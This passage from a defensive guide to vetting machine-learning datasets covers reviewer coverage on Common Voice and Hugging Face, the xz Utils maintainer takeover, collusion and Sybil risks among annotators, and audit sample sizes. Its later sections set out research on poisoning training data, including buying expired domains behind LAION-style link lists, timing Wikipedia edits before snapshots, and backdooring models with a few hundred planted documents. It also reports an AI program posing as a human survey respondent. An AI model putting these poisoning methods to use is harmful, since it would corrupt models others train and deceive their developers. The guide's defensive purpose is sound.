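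There is also no minimum wait before a clip is published. Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice v24.0 Dataset Release Timeline* (2025) gives 5 December 2025 as the closing date for contributions to version 24.0 and 17 December as the planned publication date. A clip recorded on the last evening could therefore be public in 12 days, probably without enough votes. Reviewers can also fall far behind. Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash (2026) found in *From Scarcity to Scale* that the Pashto collection grew from 1.49 hours in June 2023 to 2,769 hours in December 2025, but that volunteers had validated only 35.2% of those hours.

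A dataset on Hugging Face may have had no review. The site hosts about 1.5 million datasets, according to its *Hub documentation*. Other users can propose changes to a dataset, but its owner decides whether to accept them and can replace any file without asking anyone. One upload, CS-224s' *common-voice*, contains tables from Common Voice. Its page lists one contributor and four changes, the latest described as "Delete data". This history shows when files changed, but an owner can merge all past changes into one, which removes the earlier versions from view.

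| Question | Wikipedia | Common Voice | User upload on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may add or edit? | Anyone, on most pages | Anyone may record or vote | The account holder, or members of the organisation that owns it |
| Does anyone check identity? | No | No | Not beyond an email address |
| Who reviews changes? | Volunteers, usually after publication | At least two voters for a validated clip | Nobody, unless the owner arranges it |
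| How long is the wait? | None on most pages | Until the next release, about every three months | None |
| Is the history public and reversible? | Yes, edit by edit | Only by comparing releases | Usually, but the owner can erase it |

What reviewers check for matters as much as how many reviewers there are. In *Low Quality Russian Script Speech dataset. Synthesized voices*, Libra, a volunteer on the Common Voice forum, reported that about 40–50% of the 100 to 200 Russian clips they had checked were computer-generated voices. This is one person's estimate from a small sample, but the review process could let such clips through. Common Voice asks voters whether the audio matches the text, and advises them to approve a clip if they can hear and understand it. A synthetic voice that reads the sentence correctly meets both conditions, so more voters answering the same question wouldn't help. People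 who submit these clips may not be trying to sabotage the dataset, as another contributor had assumed that the project wanted synthetic voices for variety.

### Checking the maintainers

Maintainers accept changes and publish new versions, so they can often bypass the rules that apply to everyone else. A developer can start by checking the maintainers' track records. Someone who has published datasets for years, under a name that also appears on a university's website or on papers with known co-authors, has a reputation to lose. A new account with no other work gives the developer little to check, though it may belong to an honest beginner.

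The next check is how many people can publish a release. If only one person can, nobody has to approve that person's changes, and the project may stop if they lose interest. If 20 people can, an attacker has 20 accounts to target. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) describes what one stolen password can do. In 2018 an attacker took over the account of SSH Decorator's author and changed the code of this security software to send users' secret keys to the attacker. The safest arrangement is a small group in which one person must approve another's changes. Outsiders can't always tell whether a project works this way, because Hugging Face lets paying organisations hide their list of members, so the developer may have to ask.

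Maintainers' replies to error reports are also informative. A member of the Common Voice team told Libra that synthetic voices were "definitely not welcome", asked volunteers to vote against them and promised to discuss prevention with colleagues. That is a good reply, but it didn't remove anything from the data. A developer who plans to use the Russian recordings should check whether a later release removes the synthetic voices.

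Changes of maintainer deserve the most attention. Lohn gives the example of Event-Stream, free software downloaded two million times a week. Its developer grew tired of maintaining it and passed it to another volunteer, who immediately changed the code to steal Bitcoin from users of one digital wallet.

The attacker in the xz Utils case was far more patient. xz Utils is a free file compression program included in many versions of the Linux operating system. Its founder, Lasse Collin, maintained it as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs the events from public emails and code. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, harmless improvements. The following spring, other accounts began to complain that Collin was too slow. "Jigar Kumar" wrote that there would be no progress without a new maintainer. When Collin mentioned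 long-term mental health problems, "Dennis Ens" suggested passing the project on. Many of the email addresses behind these accounts appear nowhere else on the internet, and Cox thinks they were probably fakes meant to push Collin into giving Tan more control.

It worked, and by the end of December 2022 Tan could change the code directly, without anyone having to approve the additions, according to The Intercept (2024). Tan published a first release in March 2023 and gained control of the project's web page in January 2024. The attack began in February 2024, nearly 28 months after Tan's first contribution. Tan added a backdoor, in this case a hidden way to run commands on other people's computers, and concealed it in the project's test files, which people rarely inspect closely. The published package also contained a malicious script that was missing from the public source code. Andres Freund,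 a software engineer, discovered the backdoor about five weeks later, when it was mostly in test versions of Linux.

A check of Tan's track record in 2023 would have found two years of competent work. Tan's promotion to maintainer was more suspicious, because a single overworked founder gave in to pressure from accounts with no history. Such a handover doesn't prove bad intent, since many honest projects have exhausted founders and pseudonymous volunteers. Still, a developer who finds one can compare the releases before and after it. For a sensitive use, it may be wise to stay with the original team's last release until someone has examined the later ones. Tan had the power to change the code for more than a year before abusing it, so a handover two years ago can still be relevant.

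Nobody has documented a similar takeover of a dataset. Such a takeover might be easier, though, because most large datasets consist of images, sound or text that no maintainer checks in full, much like the test files where Tan hid the backdoor.

### Institutions and verification badges

A university, company or foundation behind a dataset gives the developer someone to contact and some reason to expect corrections. An uploader can name any institution, so the developer should check whether the institution's own website links to the dataset, and to which copy. It also helps to find out who pays for upkeep, since a team whose grant ended years ago may no longer fix errors. A named contact who answers email is better than a general address, but a general address is still useful if someone replies.

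Common Voice does well on these points. Mozilla describes it on its own site, pays for it through grants and donations, and gives an email address. The Mozilla Foundation also states on its Hugging Face page that, since October 2025, the datasets are available only through its own platform, Mozilla Data Collective. This makes unofficial copies easy to recognise. One Hugging Face user has uploaded *Mozilla Common Voice 26.0*, a repackaged German version with about 951,000 clips and an added column of phonetic spellings. The uploader is open about this and names the original release, so a developer can compare the two. But Mozilla's backing doesn't extend to the copy, and only the uploader can vouch for the new column. (Mozilla's page for the English dataset forbids re-hosting, despite a licence that otherwise gives up nearly all rights.)

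Verification badges on hosting sites certify less than many users probably assume. On Hugging Face, an organisation on a paid plan can get a badge by confirming that it controls a web domain. GitHub's *Organization domain verification* (2018) introduced a similar badge, which confirms that an organisation owns the domains on its profile. A badge therefore makes it much less likely that a stranger is impersonating a university, but it doesn't mean that the university has approved a particular dataset or that anyone has inspected the records. The lack of a badge means little, since many honest researchers have no paid plan.

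The badge also can't show who is using the account. Every member of a Hugging Face organisation can contribute to its datasets unless an administrator restricts their role. An organisation can also let anyone with a matching email address join, which at a university could mean thousands of students. People can also keep their access after they leave. thomlake, an employee of the job site Indeed, asked on Hugging Face's forum to take over the company's organisation because neither of its two administrators worked there any more. Until Hugging Face transferred it, the two former employees could still publish under the company's name.

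On Hugging Face, "safe" next to a file means that automatic scans found no malicious software in it, and "verified" next to a change refers to its digital signature. The CS-224s upload has both marks, but a table full of wrong labels could have them too, because neither check covers whether the contents are true.

### Stars, downloads and citations

A dataset's popularity is weak evidence that it can be trusted when users never check the data, as with the stroke and diabetes tables. People can also inflate the numbers used to measure popularity.

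Stars, which users award with one click, are the easiest to fake. People sell them, and Hao He and colleagues estimated in 2024 that GitHub had about 4.5 million suspected fake stars. Download counts are almost as easy to inflate. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, all the files that one IP address downloads within five minutes count as one download, and requests for only a file's details count too. A script on one computer could therefore send a request every six minutes and add 240 downloads a day. A company's software can also inflate the count unintentionally by reloading a dataset each time it runs a test. Hugging Face's public figures do not count unique users.

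Citations take more effort to fake, but a developer still learns more from one user who examined the records and published the faults than from 1,000 citations or downloads. All three measures also describe the past. Event-Stream's two million weekly downloads were real, but they resulted from the old maintainer's work. They also made the software a more attractive target.

### Testing the annotators

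A contribution policy does little to stop annotators from mislabeling data, because their work requires permission to assign labels. Lohn imagines a junior data collector who secretly works for a foreign intelligence agency and labels pictures of fighter jets as passenger jets. Project managers can test annotators in several ways, and a developer can ask the publisher which tests the managers used.

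The simplest is to mix in hidden questions, which are records whose correct labels the manager already knows. Suppose each has four possible answers and the pass mark is eight out of ten. Someone who guesses at random has a 25% chance on each question, so the probability of passing is:

P(at least 8 right) = 45(0.25)⁸(0.75)² + 10(0.25)⁹(0.75) + (0.25)¹⁰ ≈ 0.0004

That is 0.04%, or about one guesser in 2,400. The test is much weaker when there are only two possible answers, such as "spam" and "legitimate", because a guesser passes 5.5% of the time. Using 20 questions with the same 80% pass mark reduces this to 0.6%.

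A saboteur is much more likely to pass than a guesser. Suppose an annotator labels three classes correctly and always mislabels the fourth. This annotator is certain to pass if no more than two of the ten questions come from the fourth class, and will pass 53% of the time if each question is equally likely to come from any class. Managers can catch more saboteurs by setting a separate pass mark for each class, but someone who mislabels only one company's newsletters will still pass unless those newsletters are among the hidden questions. If managers reuse the questions, annotators may also recognise them or share the answers.

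Another common method is to give each record to three annotators and accept the majority's label. This works well against independent mistakes, but less well if annotators collude. Let *a* be the share of annotators who are colluding, and suppose the manager assigns records at random from a large pool. The colluders control a record if at least two of its three annotators belong to their group:

P(control) = 3a²(1 − a) + a³ = 3a² − 2a³

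If 10% of annotators collude, they control 2.8% of the labels, which would be about 1,400 for the firm with 50,000 emails. If 30% collude, they control 21.6%. Collecting five votes per record instead of three would reduce the 10% group's control to 0.9%, at a higher cost. The Common Voice rule is equivalent to a three-vote majority, because the first side to get two votes wins. The formula no longer applies if colluders can choose which records they label, because they can all label the same ones.

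Random assignment also limits what colluders can do to a chosen target. They would control the labels on only about 2.8% of a competitor's newsletters, and the honest labels on the rest would probably outweigh theirs. Random assignment protects less against a backdoor, because the colluders' records could be almost the only ones containing the trigger, if they can also insert it into those records.

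### Agreement scores and the Dawid-Skene model

Repeated labels also let a manager measure how often annotators agree. The raw percentage can mislead, because people often agree by chance. If two annotators each mark 10% of emails as spam at random, they will agree on 82% of them. Scores called kappa correct for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

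If the two annotators agree on 91% of emails, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. For *Quantifying and Reducing Speaker Heterogeneity within the Common Voice Corpus*, Zhang, Farhadipour and colleagues (2025) had five members of their team judge whether pairs of Common Voice recordings came from the same speaker. On the 150 pairs that all five heard, kappa was 0.45, which they describe as moderate. The five were researchers doing their best, so the low score probably reflects a hard task. A high score can also be misleading, because annotators will agree if they collude or all misread an instruction in the same way.

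Kappa describes a group of annotators, while the Dawid-Skene model estimates how reliable each one is. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published it in 1979, with an example in which several doctors had assessed the same patients and no one knew the right answers. For each annotator, the model estimates a table with a row for every true class and a column for every label. Each entry is the probability that the annotator gives that label to a record of that class.

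The calculation begins with a guess at the true classes, usually from majority votes. The program uses these to estimate how common each class is and to fill in every annotator's table. It then recalculates the probable class of each record, giving more weight to annotators who appear more reliable:

P(true class is j) ∝ (share of class j) × (product, over the record's annotators, of the probability that each would give the observed label if the class were j)

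The program repeats the two steps until the numbers barely change. Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common, two annotators are right 60% of the time, and a third is right 95% of the time. The first two label an email "legitimate" and the third labels it "spam". The weight for spam is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.152, and the weight for legitimate mail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.018. The model therefore gives a probability of spam of 0.152 / (0.152 + 0.018), or about 89%, even though two of the three annotators chose "legitimate".

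Because each class has its own row, the model can show when an annotator is accurate overall but bad at one class. It would not reveal an annotator who mislabels only newsletters if newsletters are a small part of the "legitimate" class. The basic model also assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. A colluding group breaks this assumption, and if the group is large enough, the model may rate the colluders as reliable and the honest annotators as unreliable.

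Developers can run the model themselves only if the publisher releases each annotator's labels, with a code in place of the name. Common Voice releases the number of votes for and against each clip but not who cast them, so a downloader can't tell whether the same two people approved 10,000 clips.

### Fake accounts and AI-written answers

The formula for collusion counts accounts rather than people. If a project has 900 honest annotators and one person opens 100 accounts, that person controls 10% of the pool without recruiting anyone. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, and on Wikipedia the extra accounts are called sockpuppets. The accounts that pressed Collin to hand over xz Utils were probably sockpuppets too, although their purpose was to create the appearance of public demand.

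Managers can look for accounts that were opened on the same day, are active at the same hours or make the same unusual mistakes. Limiting new accounts also helps. Wikipedia allows only six temporary accounts per internet connection in 24 hours, created at least ten minutes apart, though an attacker with many connections could get around this.

A dataset's reported number of contributors may therefore be wrong. The English Common Voice release lists 99,724 speakers, but this is a count of IDs. Zhang and colleagues explain that someone who records without an account may get a new ID for each device or session, and that several people may share one ID. They compared the voices within each ID in 76 languages and estimated that, on average, 3.5% of a language's recordings did not match the ID's main voice. For Taiwanese Southern Min, the figure was 21.8%. They did not measure how many people have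 several IDs, which matters more to anyone worried about fake accounts.

Even a correct count of contributors doesn't show whether a few people did most of the work. Jahani and colleagues calculated a Gini coefficient of 0.941 for the validated Pashto clips. The coefficient is 0 when everyone contributes equally and close to 1 when one person contributes nearly everything. You would get the same value if about 390 of the 6,654 speakers had recorded equal amounts and the rest nothing. Such uneven contribution is common in volunteer projects and is not a sign of fraud, but it means that a few careless or dishonest contributors could affect much of the dataset.

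AI tools now let one person easily answer as many people. In a 2025 article on crowd work, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% of workers used a language model to summarise texts when nobody told them not to. Asking them not to and making it harder, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. Their experiments date from 2023, so the figure may be higher now. Also in 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI program that posed as a human survey respondent and passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. His experiment didn't measure how often this happens in practice, and it tested surveys rather than labelling. Still, hidden questions that any good language model can answer no longer show that a person did the work.

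AI-written labels can be correct, and for spam they may be better than a tired worker's. But a manager who pays three people for independent opinions may get three labels from the same model. The labels will agree and kappa will be high, but any mistakes will be shared. The Dawid-Skene model does not guard against this either. A manager can compare a sample of the labels with labels produced under supervision, and a developer can ask whether the annotators were allowed to use AI.

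### Identity checks and their cost

Requiring proof of identity would make fake accounts harder to create and let a project hold someone responsible. Lohn recommends public grants to help identify trusted contributors to machine learning projects. Requiring proof of identity is reasonable for a small team that labels medical scans, since the hospital already knows who its radiologists are.

Identity checks would do much more harm to open projects. Before temporary accounts, Wikipedia publicly displayed the IP address of anyone who edited without logging in. 404 Media reports that this could help someone preparing a defamation lawsuit, and Wikipedia also mentions the risk of political persecution. Many volunteers would probably leave if they had to show a passport. Most contributors to the English Common Voice data have not given even their gender or age, which are missing for 78% and 77%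 of speaker IDs respectively. Losing contributors would make the recordings less varied, and those with the most to fear from being identified might leave first. Mozilla also forbids anyone who downloads the data from trying to identify the speakers, so outsiders cannot check who they are.

Some evidence suggests that more privacy doesn't necessarily lead to more abuse. Wikimedia's *Follow-up investigation of temporary accounts deployment on large wikis* compared 30 days before and after the change on four large sites, including English Wikipedia. It found no significant difference in the number of edits, new registrations or blocked users. But blocks reflect only the abuse that administrators notice, and a month is short compared with Tan's two years.

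Identity checks would also miss some attackers, such as a real employee with a grudge, a thief using someone else's password, or an agent whose government supplied convincing documents. Projects can get part of the benefit with simpler measures. They can keep contributors' details private but available to a few investigators, as Wikipedia does with IP addresses, or let only established accounts approve changes. A developer who has already downloaded the data can limit how many records from any one contributor ID go into training. This reduces the influence of a single account but discards good work by the most active volunteers, which could be most of the data in a collection like the Pashto one.

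## Making sure the copy used is the copy that was checked

A developer who has traced a dataset and checked its maintainers has vetted one copy, as it was on one day. The files used in training may differ because linked images change, snapshots can include bad edits, owners can replace files without renaming them, and a search can lead to someone else's copy.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured how easily an attacker could exploit link lists and snapshots. The team, mostly from Google, studied ten popular link lists and Wikipedia without poisoning any of them.

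### Buying expired web domains

LAION-400M is a list of about 408 million images on the web, each with a caption. LAION's *Questions, answered* explains that the non-profit publishes only links and descriptions and stores none of the images. Users usually download the images with a free program called img2dataset.

If the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, anyone can register it and put new pictures at the old addresses. The published list stays the same, so each new picture is paired with the old one's caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning because the aggregator and the later user see different content at the same address.

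To find such domains, the team looked up every domain in the ten datasets in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar was also selling it. They ranked the buyable domains by cost per image. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. It would also have bought control of about 75,000 images in Kakao Brain's *COYO-700M*, which is 0.01% of the 747 million captioned images it lists. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and 0.10% of COYO-700M.

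Older lists tend to have more expired domains. In PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010, 6.48% of the images were on expired domains, compared with 0.29% in the English part of LAION-5B, a much larger list from 2022. Domains can also expire before a list is released. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released an attacker could already have bought the domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

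This attack affects only people who download the images after the domain has a new owner. To count such downloads, the team bought six expired domains from each dataset, returned an error to every visitor and logged the requests. They counted a download only if one internet address requested at least 90% of the images they controlled for that dataset, and those images made up at least half of that address's requests to their domains. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

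The attacker can't change the captions, so the team chose 1,000 images whose captions already contained a word such as "apple" and whose domains were cheap to buy. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced all 1,000 images with one unrelated picture, then trained a model. They did this for ten pictures, each with a different word, and the model gave the planted label to 60% of them. The 1,000 copies of each picture made up 0.00025% of the dataset. In a second test, they tried to make a safety filter treat harmless pictures as sexually explicit, and succeeded with 90% of them.

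The team found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack. In Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), a smaller list for which they had the original images, they looked for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. They found one, but its owner was a speculator whose server returned an advertisement for every image request. They also found nothing malicious in LAION-400M, though this is weaker evidence because they inspected only a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains with changed images.

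### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids programs from crawling the live site and offers regular snapshots instead, so most training data from Wikipedia comes from those snapshots. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a bad edit made at a random time will rarely be in a snapshot. But an attacker who knows when the snapshot program will copy an article can edit it just beforehand, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning.

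In 2022, English Wikipedia made snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs, each with its own share of the articles, copied them in order of their ID numbers, which took nearly a day in total. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, published the start time while the snapshot was running. The programs' speed barely changed from one snapshot to the next, so an attacker could estimate when they would reach any article:

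predicted copying time = start of this snapshot + (time the previous snapshot copied the article − start of the previous snapshot)

If the program copied an article seven hours into the previous snapshot, and the new snapshot starts at 02:00, it should reach the article at about 09:00. Wikimedia doesn't publish the time each article is copied, but it publishes the time of every edit. The team compared the edits that made it into a snapshot with those that just missed it, and could estimate the copying times to within 27 minutes on average. Most of their predictions for the next snapshot were within about 30 minutes of these estimates.

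They also needed to know how long a bad edit survives. They thought it would be unethical to vandalise articles to find out, so they studied 18 months of past edits. They searched for edits whose comments marked them as reversals, and measured the time since the previous edit. About 32% of reversals took more than an hour.

An attacker has to balance two risks. If the edit is too late, it misses the snapshot, and if it is too early, a volunteer may undo it in time. For any chosen timing, the team estimated the share of edits that would succeed:

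share = average over all articles of (1 if the edit is in time, 0 if not) × (probability that nobody undoes it before the copy)

The estimate counts an edit as in time only if it was made before the earliest plausible copying time, and as surviving only if nobody would have undone it by the latest. Both choices lower the estimate. Of the many edit timings tested, the most successful would have left the edit in the copies of 6.5% of articles.

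The 6.5% is an upper estimate for a mass attack, since Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried to vandalise every article in a day. But the calculation allows only one attempt per article. An attacker targeting a single company's article could repeat the edit each time a volunteer removed it, which would improve the chance of success. Smaller Wikipedias were often easier targets because their snapshots take less time and are more predictable. Of 35 other languages studied, 22 had a higher estimate than English. The median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%.

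### Checking each item against a hash

An aggregator can defend against changed links by publishing a cryptographic hash for every item. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and it changes if the file changes at all. The aggregator computes the hash when collecting an image and lists it beside the image's address. The user's program downloads the image, computes the hash again and discards the image if the two codes differ.

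SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 64-character hash. Suppose a record consists of the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", with no full stop or line break at the end. The publisher lists its hash, which begins d7a8fbb307d7. The table gives three possible results when a user downloads the record.

| Text the user receives | Start of its SHA-256 hash | Action |
|---|---|---|
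| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | d7a8fbb307d7 | Keep |
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog. | ef537f25c895 | Discard |
| hello world | b94d27b9934d | Discard |

In practice the program compares all 64 characters. The second text differs from the original by one full stop and the third is completely different, but you can't tell this from the hashes. A failed check also doesn't show whether a change was harmless or malicious.

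Hash checks can reject many harmless images, because websites often resize, crop or compress their pictures, which changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues had a 2018 copy of CC3M, with 3.3 million images, and downloaded the same links again in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who insisted on a match would have lost another 1.8 million images, probably almost all of them harmless, and kept a third of the original dataset.

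A perceptual hash describes roughly what an image looks like, so a resized copy usually still matches. COYO-700M includes one for each image, but Carlini and colleagues reject it as a defence because an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's perceptual hash. Another compromise is to discard a changed image only if its domain has also changed owners since the list came out, which is the test the team used to search for attacks. This would keep many harmless images but would miss an attacker who broke into a website without buying its domain.

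### What the affected datasets have changed

The team warned the maintainers of all ten link lists. Six now come with hashes of the images: CC3M, its larger successor Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. Two of the other four, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had hashes, but most of the popular programs for downloading them did not check them. COYO-700M seems to have kept only its perceptual hash. According to Ecosyste.ms' *COYO-700M* page, as of May 2024 nobody had updated the project's files since November 2022, before the study came out. Carlini and colleagues also list three datasets that appeared after their warning, all without hashes.

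The hashes protect only people who use them. The team added a checking option to img2dataset, which accounted for about three quarters of the requests to their domains, but its documentation shows that the option is off by default. For LAION-5B, the user has to add `--compute_hash "md5" --verify_hash '["md5","md5"]'` to the command. The documentation warns that some of the rejected images are still good. LAION made the hashes for LAION-400M optional too. Carlini and colleagues say this was because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

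A hash also can't detect a change made before the hash was computed. LAION (2024) assembled the list for LAION-5B in the summer of 2022 but computed the hashes in March 2023, in response to the study. If someone replaced an image in between, the hash matches the replacement.

The command for LAION-5B uses MD5, an older method than SHA-256. Researchers have known for years how to make two different files with the same MD5 hash. Someone who supplied an original picture could have prepared a harmless version and a harmful one with the same hash, then swapped them after the check. Someone who buys the domain later can't easily do this, because the new picture would have to match a hash that already exists.

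### Randomising or delaying snapshots

Hashes don't stop the attack on Wikipedia, because the bad edit is in the official snapshot and the official hash is correct. Carlini and colleagues propose two other defences, one of which is for Wikimedia to copy the articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker wouldn't know when to edit them. Volunteers took about 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, so the team estimates this would protect roughly 90% of articles (1 − 2.5/24) from a single malicious edit.

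The more thorough defence is for Wikimedia to make a snapshot, hold it for a day, and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in that time. The team estimated that volunteers undo 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a day's wait would leave 10% of it in the snapshot. Neither defence works well for articles that few people read, or for false statements subtle enough to look like honest edits.

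Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the problem before the study came out. The snapshots have changed since, though apparently for other reasons. In January 2026, Wikimedia (2026) published a new set of exports and cut all snapshots to one a month, which gives attackers fewer opportunities. The notes on the change don't mention random order or a waiting period. The new exports draw on an internal table that Wikimedia updates daily, so the 6.5% estimate may not apply to them. But the older file of just the articles and a few related pages still comes from the old system.

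Developers can impose a delay themselves by taking one month's snapshot, looking up the edit history a month later, and removing any text that volunteers have since deleted as vandalism. This takes more work than using the latest file, and the articles will be a month older.

### Fixing a version and signing it

A developer should also record which version of a dataset the team checked. On Hugging Face, each change to a dataset has an identifier, which a developer can use to download the files as they were after that change. Without the identifier, the software downloads the latest version, which may differ from the one the team checked. Owners can delete old versions, so the developer should keep a copy too. If the dataset is a list of links to images, fixing the version of the list doesn't stop the images from changing, so the developer has to keep the images or their hashes.

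Staying on an old version also means missing corrections. In December 2023, a Stanford researcher reported that LAION-5B contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset and released a corrected version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION had removed 2,236 suspect links, using the hashes from March 2023 to find known images without opening them, and urged everyone to switch to the new version. A developer who keeps using one version should still follow the maintainers' announcements and compare each new release with the old one before adopting it.

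If the hashes are on the same page as the files, an intruder who replaces a file can replace its hash as well. A digital signature makes this harder. The publisher signs the release with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder without the secret key can't produce a valid signature for an altered file. The developer needs to get the public key from somewhere other than the download page, because an intruder could replace a key posted there too.

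*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the NSA, CISA, FBI and partner agencies in allied countries, recommends that publishers sign the original data and that whoever makes a later change signs the new version. It also advises users to sign a dataset when it arrives and to store any lasting change, such as a resized image, as a new entry. This advice is relevant to img2dataset, which computes its hashes before it shrinks each image to 256 by 256 pixels. The files on the developer's disk will no longer match the published hashes, so the developer should compute new hashes for the finished training set and check the files against them just before training.

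A matching hash proves that two files are the same, and a valid signature proves that someone with the secret key approved the file. Neither shows that the contents are good. If UCI had published a hash for its heart disease files, every faithful copy would have passed the check despite containing the reversed list of chest-pain codes. A signature on the backdoored xz Utils release would have shown only that it came from Jia Tan, who was by then a legitimate maintainer.

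Official files can also be wrong by accident. *20250901 enwiki dump is triple the normal size* (OloffTheMeta, 2025) reported a fault in the September 2025 snapshot of English Wikipedia. The main file was about 75 gigabytes, although its parts added up to less than 24. A Wikimedia engineer found that the job that joins the parts had run four times, and suspected that each rerun had added to the unfinished file left by the previous run. The list of MD5 hashes was also damaged. It was 476 bytes, compared with 124 kilobytes the month before. Wikimedia repaired the files later that month.

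A hash computed from the oversized file would have matched it, so a developer should also compare a new release's size and number of records with those of the previous one. Wikimedia's newer exports each come with a list of SHA-256 hashes. In Wikimedia's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025), an engineer tests the list with the command `sha256sum --check SHA256SUMS`, which prints "OK" beside each file that matches.

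### Look-alike names and unofficial copies

A developer who pins the version and checks every hash can still have the wrong dataset. On Hugging Face, a dataset's full name combines an account name with a short name, and different accounts can use the same short name. Anyone can therefore open an account that looks like a well-known organisation's and upload altered data under the short name developers expect.

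Most unofficial copies are probably innocent, and users often have practical reasons to choose them. In the forum thread *Cannot load Conll2003*, a user couldn't open CoNLL-2003, a dataset for teaching programs to recognise names in text. Someone suggested loading "lhoestq/conll2003" instead, and it worked. The advice was reasonable, because that account belongs to a developer of Hugging Face's own software. But the answer didn't say whose account it was, so the user couldn't tell from it whether the copy came from a trusted developer or from a stranger who had planted something in it.

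A link from the maker's own website is again the best guide. For example, Wikimedia Enterprise (2025), the foundation's commercial service, announced on its site that it had put a structured version of Wikipedia on Kaggle. It also has a page about its dataset on Hugging Face. A developer who finds *structured wikipedia* by searching Hugging Face should start from that page and confirm that the dataset belongs to Wikimedia's account.

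If an unofficial copy is supposed to be identical, its hashes should match the original's. Often they don't, because the uploader has converted the files to another format. The developer then has to load both versions, compare the records, and account for every difference before using the more convenient copy.

### Files that can run code

Some dataset files can harm a computer before training starts. Many older datasets on Hugging Face included a loading script, a small program that downloaded and arranged the records. When a user loaded the dataset, the script ran on the user's computer, where it could also have read passwords or deleted files.

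In 2025, Hugging Face removed support for these scripts in version 4.0.0 of `datasets`, its software for loading data. This version stops with an error message if it finds a script, but old scripts can stay on the website. In *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError*, NelsonGc reported that GAIA, a set of test questions for AI assistants, no longer loaded because it relied on a script. One of GAIA's maintainers replied that they had not yet had time to convert it.

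One alternative to the copy, given in the CoNLL-2003 thread, is to load such a dataset with an older version of the software (3.6.0 or earlier). These versions still run scripts, so using them brings back the risk that Hugging Face wanted to remove.

Data files without a script can be dangerous too. Pickle, a format for saving Python objects, can contain instructions that run when someone opens the file. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face whose Pickle files contained malicious code that the site's scanner had not flagged. People also distribute datasets as Pickle files. Formats such as CSV and Parquet store tables and have no such feature, so a developer should choose them where possible.

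If the only available version needs a script or comes as a Pickle file, the developer can read any script first, then open the dataset on an isolated computer that has no stored passwords and no access to the company's network. The developer can then save the records as Parquet, compute a hash of the new file, and move only that file to the training machine.

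## Reading a sample: how many records to inspect and whether they belong

A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed, but someone still has to look at its contents. Few teams can read a whole dataset, so they draw a random set of records, called an audit sample, and inspect it by eye. The sample can show whether the records match the documentation and roughly how common any fault is. Programs can then run simpler checks on every record.

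### Drawing the sample

The developer numbers every record, across all files if there are several, and has a program pick numbers at random so that each record has the same chance of being chosen. The program should start from a fixed value, called a seed, which the developer writes down so that another reviewer can draw the same records. Reviewers should keep every record the program picks, because replacing the ones that are tedious or hard to judge would probably make the dataset look cleaner than it is.

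The first few hundred rows are no substitute for a random sample, because most files have some order. An aggregator may have put all the legitimate emails before the spam, or added each new source at the end. Someone who planted records and could choose their position probably wouldn't put them at the top.

Previews on hosting sites have the same weakness. Hugging Face's *Data Studio*, the manual for its built-in viewer, says that the pages of the biggest datasets show only the first 100 rows. For other large datasets, depending on the format, the viewer may cover only the first 5 gigabytes. That is certainly enough data, but the first 5 gigabytes of a sorted web crawl could all come from the same month, so they may not represent the full dataset as accurately as the manual says they should. The uploader can also choose which files the viewer displays.

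### How many records to read

The size of the sample depends on how rare a fault the developer wants to catch. Suppose a share *p* of the records are faulty. A randomly chosen record is sound with probability 1 − p, so *n* records are all sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one faulty record is therefore:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, (1 − p)ⁿ must equal 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the developer needs about 3/p records.

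| Share of records that are faulty | Records needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Chance of seeing one in 300 records |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 299 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 26% |
| 0.0025% (250 in 10 million) | About 120,000 | 0.7% |

The last row is for a hypothetical dataset of ten million documents, 250 of them planted. In the main experiment by Souly and colleagues, that number gave every model a backdoor. Reading 120,000 documents at one minute each would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, and the reader would come across three of the planted documents on average.

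Reading a sample is a good way to find common faults but a very poor way to find a careful attacker, because reviewers also have to recognise the faulty records they read. If they notice only a share *d* of them, they need to read about 3/(pd) records, so missing half doubles the work. A page of gibberish is easy to notice, but for clean-label poison *d* may be close to zero, and then no sample is large enough.

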